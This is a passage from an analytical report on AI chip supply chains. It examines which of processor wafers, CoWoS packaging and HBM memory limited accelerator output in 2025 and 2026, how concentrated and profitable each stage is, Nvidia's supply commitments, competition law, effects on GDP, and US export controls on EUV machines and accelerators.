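| Processors | 3.35 million wafers | 2 dies, with 39 good ones per wafer | 59 million B300s |
| Packaging | 600,000 wafers | 1/15 of a wafer | 8.1 million |
| Memory | $31.6 billion | 288 GB, or $4,320 | 6.6 million |

Memory is the limit, at 6.6 million B300s. The real factories also made many other accelerators that year, so this isn't an estimate of actual output. Its use is in showing what more supply would achieve:

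| Change in supply | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 million | – |
| 20% more processor wafers | 6.6 million | None |
| 20% more packaging wafers | 6.6 million | None |
| 20% more memory | 7.9 million | +20% |

A second 20% increase in memory would raise output by less than 3%, because output would then reach the packaging limit of 8.1 million. A higher packaging yield raises output whichever supply is short. If the yield rose from 90% to the 98% that TSMC now reports, the same memory would go into 9% more working accelerators.

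The result is fairly robust. Memory remains the limit at any price in Epoch AI's range of $14 to $17 per gigabyte and at either end of its packaging range. The weakest input is the assumption that 15 packages fit on a wafer. If only 12 fit, packaging would be the limit by a small margin.

The processor figure of 59 million is less useful, because reaching it would require every phone and PC maker to give up its wafers. It also includes 3-nanometre wafers, while the B300 uses a version of the 5-nanometre process. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply about 2.2 million wafers from the 5-nanometre family, enough for 38 million B300s. Making enough B300s to use up all the memory would have taken only 375,000 of those wafers, or 17%.

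A change of product can change which stage limits output, even if no factory changes. Nvidia's move from the H100 to the B300 helped turn a packaging shortage into a memory shortage. An H100 has one processor die and 80 gigabytes of memory, and its package is roughly 60% of the size of a B300's, so perhaps 27 would fit on a wafer. At that rate, the 2025 packaging supply would have been enough for 14.6 million H100s, and the memory supply, at the same price per gigabyte, would have been enough for 23.7 million, so packaging would have been the limit.

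### How Epoch AI estimated AI's share

Epoch AI also worked backwards from the accelerators that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold. It calculated what those chips had used up and compared the result with world supply.

Most of the work is matching sales to dates of manufacture. Accelerators are sold weeks after their parts are made, so for every 100 sold in the second quarter, Epoch AI assigns the processor wafers for about 77 and the packaging and memory for about 67 to the first quarter.

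An estimate based only on sales would leave out chips that companies had made or started but not sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of that to GPUs and divides this share by the cost of making each chip to estimate the number of chips. It assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips had already entered packaging and so had used memory too. The inventory included about 700,000 finished H200s. Google and Amazon don't report comparable inventories, so the estimate probably understates what those two companies used.

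Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each yield, price and delay from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. Epoch AI reports the median result and the range that contains 90% of the results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the four companies' calculated use of HBM in 2025 exceeded world supply in about 5% of the runs. This almost never happened for CoWoS. Exceeding world supply is impossible, so some combinations of plausible inputs must be wrong.

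Epoch AI and TrendForce give similar estimates of Nvidia's share of HBM, at 69% and 68%. Estimates for Google differ more. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 CoWoS wafers for Google in 2025, while the bank JP Morgan attributes 96,000 to Broadcom. The bank's figure may include chips that Broadcom made for other customers.

This work produced the shares for 2025 mentioned earlier: over 90% of CoWoS and HBM, but only about 12% of leading-edge processor wafers. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says the four designers take 80% to 85% of CoWoS. The quarterly figures in its methodology explain most of the difference:

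| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 98% |
| January to March 2025 | 99% |
| April to June 2025 | 83% |
| July to September 2025 | 86% |
| October to December 2025 | 84% |

The lower figure, 84%, describes the period after TSMC had expanded. For the whole of 2025, the methodology gives 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of processor wafers. It puts CoWoS supply at about 640,000 wafers, compared with 600,000 in the earlier estimate, because it covers the calendar year and leaves out the tighter final months of 2024. The four designers used roughly 560,000 wafers, which is 87% of the newer supply figure and 93% of the earlier one. The two versions also treat inventories differently. The 87% figure is the better single number for 2025, while 84% is the better guide to whether packaging was still short at the end of the year.

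### Why a high share doesn't prove a shortage

Epoch AI concluded from these shares that packaging and memory were the main limits on accelerators in 2025. That is probably right, but the shares alone don't establish it. CoWoS and HBM are used almost entirely for AI and similar chips, so AI chips would have accounted for nearly all sales even if the factories had been half empty.

This mistake is less likely with the CoWoS figures because they measure use as a share of capacity. That share would fall if TSMC built far more than its customers needed. The HBM figures measure use as a share of sales, so an idle memory factory wouldn't appear in them. The four designers took 97% of the HBM sold in the last quarter of 2025, so they had hardly any other buyers left to outbid, but the memory makers may still have had spare capacity.

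The 16% of CoWoS capacity that the four designers didn't use in late 2025 wasn't necessarily spare either. It includes chips for Meta, Microsoft and others, stocks held by suppliers, idle machines and errors in Epoch AI's estimates. In the last quarter of 2024, over a third of the HBM market was unexplained, mostly because Chinese companies were stockpiling before new export controls.

To show that a stage is short of capacity, an analyst needs evidence that buyers want more than they can get. Prices can be misleading evidence in this industry. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible rise in October 2026 that TSMC had not confirmed. On a wafer costing $17,000, 20% is $3,400, or about $230 per package. A company that sells the accelerator for $30,000 wouldn't order fewer because of that, and TSMC would still have to ration its capacity. A shortage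 can therefore be severe even when prices rise only modestly. HBM prices even fell in the year to mid-2026, though the makers had already promised most of their output.

Waiting times help identify the limiting stage when the normal wait is known. The wait for the circuit boards in optical transceivers rose from six weeks to six months, which was a clear sign of a shortage. An eight-month wait for a packaging machine means little without the usual figure. Unfilled orders are less reliable, because a buyer who expects to receive half of what it orders may order twice what it needs.

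TSMC tries to correct for this. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC's estimate of demand takes account of cloud companies' finances, construction and power supply, and that demand still exceeded supply in October 2026. This is better evidence than a list of orders. But TSMC was speaking on a day when Asian chip shares fell sharply, and had strong reason to reassure investors.

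Money paid or promised in advance is the most convincing sign that a stage limits output, since buyers lose little by exaggerating an order until they have to pay for it. According to Epoch AI, customers offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix and the EUV machines to go in them. Nvidia's $540 billion of commitments to suppliers and customers exceed a year of its revenue at the latest quarter's rate. But commitments can also create a shortage for other buyers. If Nvidia reserves memory that would have gone to AMD, AMD runs short even though the factories produce as much as before.

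### When AI can outbid phones

Processor wafers were different in 2025 because they had many other users. If AI's share of the wafers is a, and it wants to grow by a fraction g before any new factory opens, then:

share of other users' wafers needed = a × g ÷ (1 − a)

Outbidding phone makers for wafers works well while AI is a small customer, but becomes steadily harder as its share grows. If AI uses 12% of wafers, it could grow by 20% by taking 2.7% of other users' wafers, which phone makers would hardly notice. At a 40% share, the same growth would take 13% of other users' wafers, and at 60% it would take 30%.

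TSMC's revenue suggests that this change is well under way. In the third quarter of 2026, 68% came from high-performance computing and 21% from smartphones, as 张 reports. To expand high-performance computing by 20% using only capacity taken from phones, TSMC would have to give up almost two-thirds of its phone business. These are shares of revenue, and high-performance computing includes ordinary processors, so AI's share of wafers is lower. TSMC also divides capacity among customers instead of auctioning it, and it's unlikely to abandon Apple for this year's highest bidder.

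### From packaging to memory to wafers

Packaging was the first of the recent limits. In 2023, Nvidia's partners sold H100s for $30,000 to $40,000 while TSMC's packaging capacity limited supply, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC doesn't publish that capacity, so the figures below are estimates by analysts and the press. The figures up to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI uses. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI gives 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. AsiaAI.FYI's more recent *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives about 130,000 and is also the source for the 2028 figure. The 2027 figure is market talk reported by Chen.

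| Date | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–130,000 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

Multiplying year-end monthly capacity by twelve overstates the year's supply when capacity is growing. For 2025 that would give 840,000 wafers, but if capacity grew steadily from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers a month, TSMC could process about 645,000.

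Packaging capacity was tightest in the winter of 2024–25, when the four designers used practically all of it. The constraint eased unevenly from the spring as TSMC expanded. By mid-2025 stocks were building up in the older CoWoS-S, while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed tight. A total for all CoWoS would not have shown the CoWoS-L shortage.

Memory became the limiting stage during 2025. The four designers bought 64% to 68% of the world's HBM in 2024. By the third quarter of 2025 they were buying 92%, and their share was still rising. Nvidia's own purchases rose from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion in a year when the market only doubled, partly because it sold more chips and partly because the B300 has more memory.

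In 2026 the pressure spread to leading-edge wafers. Nvidia's Rubin and several custom accelerators use 3-nanometre processors, so they compete with recent phones and laptops for the same production lines. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all short by September. Nvidia and Apple still had most of that capacity, though Amazon's chip unit had obtained more 3-nanometre wafers. Other parts of the chain had also tightened by then, and Wang (2026) described the spread to equipment in June, in *AI supply chain shortages shift from chips to equipment*.

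### The likeliest limit in late 2026

The best evidence from late 2026 suggests that the supply of 3-nanometre wafers limits output most, with memory and packaging nearly as limiting. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that memory was the main limit in 2025, because Epoch AI's component estimates stop at the end of that year. For 2026, analysts have to rely on what companies say and do.

TSMC's actions are the strongest part of the case. Its extra 3-nanometre fabs and its conversion of 5-nanometre equipment would make little sense if it expected the shortage to pass in a few months. In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Broadcom, a TSMC customer, needed more wafers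 than it could get.

There is also a good case that packaging limits output. TSMC described its CoWoS packaging capacity as "extremely tight" on its July earnings call (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and EconoTimes expects pressure on both wafers and packaging through 2027 and 2028. In November Nvidia announced wider agreements with the packaging contractors Amkor and SPIL, and with two substrate makers. One of these, Taiwan's Kinsus, plans to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Nvidia wouldn't have made these agreements if it expected wafers to be the only constraint. But TSMC can add packaging capacity much faster than wafer capacity, and contractors and Intel can take some of the packaging work.

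Memory is harder to rule out as the limit. Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027, and SK Hynix's trouble with HBM4 delayed the memory that Rubin needs. But some of the shortage could ease within months if accelerator designers paid enough for memory makers to switch flexible capacity back from ordinary DRAM to HBM. The only similar reserve at a fab that makes 3-nanometre processors is the wafers it now sells to phone and PC makers.

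Companies in the supply chain plan their expansion around the same forecasts, so when demand exceeds those forecasts, every stage falls short. A memory maker won't build a factory for accelerators that nobody can package, and TSMC won't add packaging for dies it can't produce. When several stages are short together, one extra factory adds little. If wafers, packages and memory would each allow ten million accelerators, 20% more wafers would produce no additional accelerators until packaging and memory grew too.

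The limit can also differ between companies. An accelerator designer that has reserved plenty of memory may be waiting for wafers, while a competitor with enough wafers has no memory. World totals don't show this, so a government that wants to know why a particular company is short has to look at that company's contracts.

### Forecasting with a moving limit

Forecasters should work out the limit separately for each quarter, because annual totals can hide a shortage. Suppose that in the first half of a year there is enough memory for 1.0 million accelerators and enough packaging for 1.4 million. In the second half, memory rises to 1.6 million and packaging falls to 1.2 million because each package has become larger. Both supplies add up to 2.6 million over the year, but output is only 1.0 million in the first half and 1.2 million in the second, or 2.2 million in total.

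The order of the two halves also matters, because companies can store memory but not time on a packaging line. If the halves were reversed, memory for 400,000 accelerators would be left over from the first half. That memory and the second half's supply for 1.0 million would be enough to use all the packaging capacity, and output would reach 2.6 million. A forecaster therefore has to add stocks of finished dies and memory to each quarter's new supply, and treat unused packaging capacity as lost.

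Uncertainty about each stage lowers expected output as well as widening its range. If wafers and memory are each equally likely to be enough for eight or ten million accelerators, independently of each other, the average for each is nine million. Output reaches ten million only if both are high, which happens a quarter of the time, so average output is 8.5 million. Adding packaging as a third stage with the same odds lowers the average to 8.25 million. Averaging each stage first and then taking the smallest would give a forecast of nine million, which is too high. It is better to simulate the stages many times, take the smallest in each run, and then average the results. The simulation also shows how often each stage limits output, which is more informative than naming a single bottleneck for the year.

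A forecast needs separate wafer and memory figures for each chip. Rubin uses 3-nanometre wafers and HBM4, so using the B300's figures would assign Rubin's demand to the wrong production lines. Other products can also take up capacity that used to go almost entirely to accelerators. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD to take a larger share of CoWoS in 2027 because AI agents are increasing demand for ordinary processors. If that happens, a forecast that assigned all CoWoS capacity to accelerators would overestimate how many can be made.

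The expansion dates suggest that packaging capacity will grow faster than wafer capacity in 2027. CoWoS capacity would rise by more than half if it went from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000. TSMC's next 3-nanometre fabs start in the first half and the third quarter, and a new fab takes time to reach full output. Its 2-nanometre capacity should more than double, which will free some 3-nanometre wafers as phone makers move to the newer process. Kinsus doesn't expect to have all of its new substrate capacity for Nvidia until the third quarter of 2028. A forecast that assumes accelerator output will grow as fast as CoWoS capacity will probably be too high for 2027.

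## Measuring market power and finding who earns the profit

Market power is a company's ability to keep its prices well above cost. It is hard to observe from outside, so studies of the AI supply chain often start with market shares, which are easier to measure.

### Turning market shares into one number

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all the market shares, in per cent:

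HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal suppliers score 1,000. In the last quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 57% of HBM revenue, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, so:

HHI = 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For HBM, that number is about 2.4. Samsung's gains lowered the index to about 3,900 by the second quarter of 2026.

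Since 2023, US competition authorities have called a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 before. They use the index mainly to judge mergers. If companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, so a merger of Samsung and Micron would have added 2 × 22 × 21, or 924 points. In a market above 1,800, they presume a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. If a company reaches a high share without a merger, having that share is not in itself illegal.

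Akimitsu calculated the index for most stages of the AI supply chain as of July 2026:

| Market | HHI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | About 1,150 | Usage on one platform, where the top provider has 19% |
| Cloud | 1,410 | Revenue, 63% of it at three companies |
| EDA | 2,030 | Three companies with 74% |
| HBM | 4,174 | Three companies with the whole market |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | TSMC's share of 90% |
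| EUV machines | About 10,000 | ASML is the only seller |

Akimitsu concludes that markets become more concentrated further up the supply chain, from AI models back to machines and materials, while regulators and commentators focus on models and cloud companies. The individual scores are less reliable than the general pattern, which is hard to dispute because the market for EUV machines would look concentrated whichever data were used.

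### How the choice of market changes the score

The packaging score is 90². Akimitsu squares only the shares that a source gives for named suppliers, so the score omits the other 10% of the market, which would add at most 100 points even if one company held all of it. The definition of the market matters more. CoWoS is TSMC's own method, so TSMC is bound to dominate any count of CoWoS capacity. Including Intel's and Samsung's methods would lower the score, but it would treat them as real alternatives for a designer who would need years to switch.

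The EDA score is probably too low for AI chips, because it also covers software for much simpler chips. If the same three companies supplied all the software for leading-edge processors, in the same proportions, the score would be 2,030 ÷ 0.74², or about 3,700.

Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, only one company's 86% share. The fourth-quarter 2025 shares in the earlier table of designers give an index of about 4,800. Without Google and Amazon, which make chips mainly for themselves, it would be about 8,000. The higher figure is more relevant to a start-up that wants to buy accelerators, and the lower one to a study of who controls new computing capacity.

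Some of Akimitsu's scores for minerals measure countries instead of companies. China's 90% share of rare-earth processing gives a score of 8,100, the same as TSMC's share of packaging. But TSMC can set one price, while Chinese processors may compete with one another. China's score is useful for judging whether Beijing could cut off supply, but is a poor guide to prices.

Measuring by country instead of by company makes an even bigger difference for AI models. Akimitsu's index is around 490 when based on the number of models each developer released in 2025, and about 5,500 when calculated by country for the first part of 2026. The figure of 1,150 comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It excludes people who use a chatbot in its own app, so it may be well below the figure for the whole market.

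Concentration can appear to rise or fall depending on how the market is defined. Akimitsu cites a study by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues that found US concentration rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

A high score also doesn't prove that a supplier can raise its prices. Besides Shapiro's point about efficiency, Akimitsu notes that a large supplier may face powerful buyers, or newcomers who could easily enter the market. Akimitsu still argues that each market in the ranking is a step that users can't avoid. This argument is convincing for EUV machines, but it doesn't show how much ASML can charge for them.

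### Profit margins from memory to servers

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. Operating margin also subtracts research, sales and administrative costs, so it is better for comparing companies that spend very different amounts on research. The Nvidia figures come from its November results. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) is the source for the TSMC figures, and *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) is the source for SK Hynix's operating margin. The figures for the other three companies are approximate and about a year older.

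| Company | Main role in AI hardware | Period | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Memory | July to September 2026 | At least 80% | 80% |
| Nvidia | Accelerators and racks | August to October 2026 | 74.8% | 67% |
| TSMC | Processors and packaging | July to September 2026 | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| Broadcom | Custom accelerators and networking | Fiscal 2025 | 68% | 40% |
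| ASML | EUV machines | 2025 | 53% | 35% |
| Foxconn | Server assembly | 2025 | 6% | 3% |

Concentration does not determine profit. ASML's market is the most concentrated, yet SK Hynix, which has two direct competitors, has more than twice ASML's operating margin. Quarterly operating profit was $77.5 billion at Nvidia, $62.8 billion at SK Hynix and about $27 billion at TSMC.

SK Hynix's margin comes from the memory shortage. Its revenue rose 328% from a year earlier and its operating profit rose 632%, so its costs rose by only about 60%. Higher prices explain most of the gap between revenue growth and cost growth. The same three companies dominated memory in 2023, yet SK Hynix made a large loss that year.

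The 80% margin is also for SK Hynix as a whole, not for HBM alone. Bernstein estimates the company's HBM sales at $7.6 billion, less than a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, so most of the profit came from other memory. AI still contributed to that profit by making ordinary DRAM scarce.

Other companies' margins also cover more than AI hardware. Broadcom has a large software business with few direct costs, and Foxconn assembles phones. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin on Google's TPUs at about 60%, below its company-wide margin.

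Even a margin for a single product would be an imperfect measure of market power. The economist Chad Syverson, also cited by Akimitsu, warns that estimates based on company accounts depend on strong assumptions. TSMC needs a higher margin than Nvidia to earn its investors the same return, because it must keep tens of billions of dollars invested in factories and machines, while Nvidia leaves most of that expense to its suppliers. A new manufacturing process can also reduce the margin temporarily. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in TSMC's gross margin to increased shipments of 2-nanometre chips.

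Net profit is even less suitable for comparing stages, because it also reflects taxes and investment gains or losses. SK hynix (2026) reported a net profit of 39.8 trillion won for the quarter, less than half its operating profit of 83.3 trillion won.

### Why a sole supplier can earn less than its customer's customer

ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Suppose a product needs all three companies and brings in $90 more than it costs them to make. The whole $90 would be lost if any one of them pulled out, so all three are equally indispensable, and the split depends on what else each company could do and how it sets its prices.

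ASML has only a few large customers, and they can postpone buying its newest machines. TSMC, for instance, is waiting until 2030 to adopt High-NA EUV machines. An EUV machine prints chips for many years after ASML sells it. If accelerators become more valuable during that time, ASML gets no extra money for the machines already in use, although it can sell more new ones. It also shares its revenue with suppliers such as Zeiss.

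Nvidia sells a new generation of accelerators every year or so and can set a new price each time. Many of its customers have written software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it expensive to switch to another designer. Nvidia also now sells more of what goes into a data centre. On the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's potential revenue per gigawatt had risen from $18 billion in the H100's generation to $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The total cost of a gigawatt had risen from about $30 billion to $60 billion. If those figures are right, Nvidia's possible share of the total cost has grown from 60% to two-thirds, provided the customer also buys its networking and ordinary processors.

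Component costs are small compared with Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent $22 billion on processor dies, memory, packaging and other parts of their accelerators in 2024, and $52 billion in 2025. Nvidia's revenue was $57 billion in the three months to October 2025. That revenue also has to cover racks, networking and research, which Epoch AI's estimates exclude, but much of it is profit.

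HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending. Its share of quarterly component costs rose from roughly half in early 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. These figures measure the memory makers' revenue from accelerators, only part of which is profit.

In August 2026 Nvidia warned that memory prices would push its gross margin down to 71% or 72% in the quarter to January 2027. It expected 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year, after raising its own prices. This doesn't necessarily mean that memory makers are taking profit from Nvidia. Suppose an accelerator costs $7,500 and sells for $30,000, a margin of 75%. If memory becomes $1,000 more expensive and Nvidia adds $1,000 to the price, the margin falls to:

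($31,000 − $8,500) ÷ $31,000 ≈ 72.6%

Nvidia still earns $22,500 on each accelerator, and its customers have paid for the whole increase.

### When each supplier adds its own markup

When companies at two successive stages of a supply chain both have market power and each adds a markup, they can charge customers more and produce less than a single company that owned both stages. The economist Joseph Spengler showed this in a 1950 article, which Akimitsu cites.

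Suppose the only cost of making an accelerator is its memory, which costs $20,000 to produce. Nobody buys at $100,000, and each $1,000 cut in price adds 1,000 sales. A company that makes both the memory and the accelerator earns most by charging $60,000. If separate companies make them, the memory maker earns most by charging the accelerator designer $60,000, and the designer then earns most by charging $80,000.

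| | Price | Accelerators sold | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $60,000 | 40,000 | $1.6 billion |
| Two companies | $80,000 | 20,000 | $1.2 billion |

Buyers get half as many accelerators and the two companies together earn less, because each ignores how its markup reduces the other's sales. The memory maker gets two-thirds of the profit because the example lets it set its price first, but in reality large suppliers and customers negotiate.

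The result changes in a shortage. If the memory factory can supply enough memory for only 20,000 accelerators, even the single company will charge $80,000, because buyers will take all 20,000 at that price. Markups then determine who gets the money but don't affect current output, though they may still affect how much capacity companies build for later years. The situation in 2026 is closer to this case.

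A long-term contract can solve the problem. If the designer promises to buy memory for 40,000 accelerators, and the two companies agree separately on how to divide the profit, both can earn more than they would with two markups. Paying in advance for a factory can serve the same purpose.

But a large buyer might also want to keep an input away from its competitors. Suppose a big designer sells 100,000 accelerators, and a rival needs memory for 10,000. The rival would make $5,000 on each, so it could pay up to $50 million extra for the memory. If the rival's sales would lower the market price of an accelerator by $1,000, the big designer would lose $100 million. The big designer could therefore afford to outbid the rival even if it never used the memory.

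### Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers

GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* put Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments at $279 billion in August 2026. By November they had reached $390 billion, according to Shilov and Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. The $540 billion total mentioned earlier also includes commitments to customers.

Nvidia can probably use most of what it has ordered. Its direct costs were about $29 billion in the quarter to October, and it expects revenue to grow by roughly 75% in the next fiscal year, according to Kerravala. If costs grew at the same rate, $390 billion of orders would cover a little less than two years of costs. In August Colette Kress, the finance chief, said the largest part of the supply commitments fell within three years. She also said customers' forecasts implied growth of 100%, more than Nvidia could supply.

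One interpretation is that Nvidia is investing efficiently, because its promises to buy encourage cautious suppliers to expand. Under its agreement with Nvidia, the substrate maker Kinsus will begin additional production in the second half of 2027. If Kinsus wouldn't have expanded otherwise, other substrate buyers lose nothing when the new lines serve only Nvidia, and they may face less competition for the old lines.

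The other interpretation is that Nvidia is shutting out competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchases effectively deny rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. It also cites SemiAnalysis as saying that supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory. That increase looks too large to be supply commitments alone, since total supply commitments were $279 billion in August.

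Nvidia is also reserving powered buildings. Under one arrangement, a campus that SoftBank Energy is planning in Ohio will house only Nvidia hardware. OpenAI is to use the first 4.25 gigawatts, and GfxSpeak reports that Nvidia's credit support for the project could reach $105 billion. An exclusive site can keep competing accelerators from using scarce electricity, just as a memory contract can keep them from using scarce HBM. The credit support also puts some of Nvidia's profit at risk, because Nvidia may have to pay if the customers it helps can't.

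Nvidia's supply contracts look more like investment in supply than exclusion of its largest rivals. Nvidia's share of HBM use rose from about 45% in early 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025, but export controls removed Chinese buyers during that time. Google still increased its share of computing capacity, and TrendForce expects Broadcom to get a larger share of CoWoS in 2026. Contracts that reserved existing production lines and left them idle would be evidence of exclusion, but Nvidia says it needs more supply than it can get.

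Smaller buyers are more exposed to shortages, whatever Nvidia intends. SK Hynix has promised more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large customers, usually for five years, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*. Suppose it has promised exactly half and production falls 10% short of plan. If the contract customers receive everything they ordered, the others lose 20% of their supply. The customers that reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's expansion wanted this kind of protection, but a start-up designing its first accelerator can rarely afford it.

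To judge a particular agreement, an analyst needs to know whether it creates new capacity, whether it stops the supplier from serving others, and how long it lasts. The analyst can't learn any of this from Nvidia's total commitments.

### What competition authorities can reach

Akimitsu argues that competition authorities can't reach the most concentrated stages because foreign companies or states control them. Authorities can't use a merger review to make China build fewer refineries or to create a second EUV manufacturer. Competition law is also poorly suited to challenging export restrictions, because they are government decisions.

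But authorities can act against foreign companies whose conduct affects their markets. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million. Several authorities can also review the same merger. Nvidia needed China's approval to buy the networking company Mellanox, and it abandoned its purchase of Arm in 2022 after the US government sued to block it and European regulators raised objections. Akimitsu's argument is right about ASML's position as the only seller, but too broad if it means that authorities can't act against the memory makers.

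High prices alone are usually legal in the United States if companies set them independently. It would also be hard to win a case claiming that Nvidia had bid too much for inputs. In 2007 the US Supreme Court considered a sawmill's claim that a rival timber company had bid too much for logs. It ruled that the sawmill had to show that the bidding made the rival sell its own product at a loss, and that the rival was likely to recover the loss later. With a gross margin near 75%, Nvidia is far from selling at a loss. Authorities would have a better chance of winning a case against a contract that prevented an important supplier from serving other designers.

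### How imports affect the national gain

A country that spends heavily on AI hardware doesn't automatically produce more. Its gross domestic product (GDP) is:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a US company spends $100 billion on data centres, including $60 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so the purchase adds $40 billion to US GDP. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure includes foreign production, not because imports themselves make the country poorer.

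The calculation is harder when a US company designed the imported chips. Much of the price of an Nvidia accelerator covers the company's design work and profit, even though the finished rack may be imported from Mexico. If Nvidia's American operations earned $30 billion of the $60 billion and statisticians counted that $30 billion as an export of design services, the addition to GDP would be $70 billion. Companies can also record such income in foreign subsidiaries, in which case some of it may be left out of US GDP.

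The same AI investment brings export income to South Korea. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 equalled more than a tenth of the country's average quarterly GDP in 2025.

A factory's output counts towards the GDP of the country it is in, but its profit counts towards the national income of its owner's country. Chips that TSMC makes in Arizona therefore add to US GDP, while TSMC's profit on them adds to Taiwan's national income. Wages paid to workers in Arizona count towards both US GDP and US national income.

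Imported accelerators can still add to GDP for years through the services they're used to produce. If $60 billion of hardware lasts five years, it loses about $12 billion in value each year. If the services add $20 billion a year to GDP, the net gain is about $8 billion a year before borrowing costs. A country that neither designs accelerators nor makes their parts loses when memory prices rise, because it pays foreign suppliers more for the same amount of computing.

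## What export controls show about each stage

Competition authorities have little power over ASML or TSMC, but governments have for years used export controls to restrict what both companies may sell. These rules forbid selling listed goods, software or services abroad without a licence. The United States and its allies have now applied them to China at almost every stage of the AI supply chain, so there is some evidence about the stages at which they work.

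### Four properties that vary by stage

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute governable. It is detectable, since large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep a physical chip from someone far more easily than it can stop them copying data or a trained model. It is also quantifiable, and only a few firms make it.

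Their argument concerns AI hardware as a whole, and it fits some stages much better than others:

| Stage | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Easily, at about 180 tonnes each | Yes, and the buyer also needs ASML's engineers | Yes, ASML knows every machine | One |
| HBM stacks | Hardly, at less than a gram each | Only until someone resells them | Yes, at the factory | Three |
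| Accelerators | Yes in a large cluster, no in a suitcase | Partly, because of resale and rental | Yes | A few designers, most of them using TSMC |
| EDA software | No, once someone has copied it | New versions and support only | Licences, but not the designs made with them | Three |
| Rented computing | The cloud firm sees the use but may not know the real user | Yes, within minutes | Yes, in chip-hours | Dozens |

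### EUV machines and the October 2022 rules

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government licensed one for export in 2018 but let the licence lapse the next year under US pressure. The aim was to keep Chinese foundries from making the densest processors, and nobody has found a way round the restriction.

Chinese foundries got further without EUV than many people expected. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC made it with DUV machines, which can print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra pass takes time and has to line up with the others, so costs rise and yields fall. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half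 as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

In October 2022 the US government restricted both finished accelerators and the equipment for making them. Chinese fabs now needed a licence to buy American machines for making processors of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or the more advanced kinds of memory. American citizens also needed permission to help such fabs. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. Chinese companies used the time between these steps to buy machines from suppliers that could still sell to them, and in spring 2024 China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting, ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

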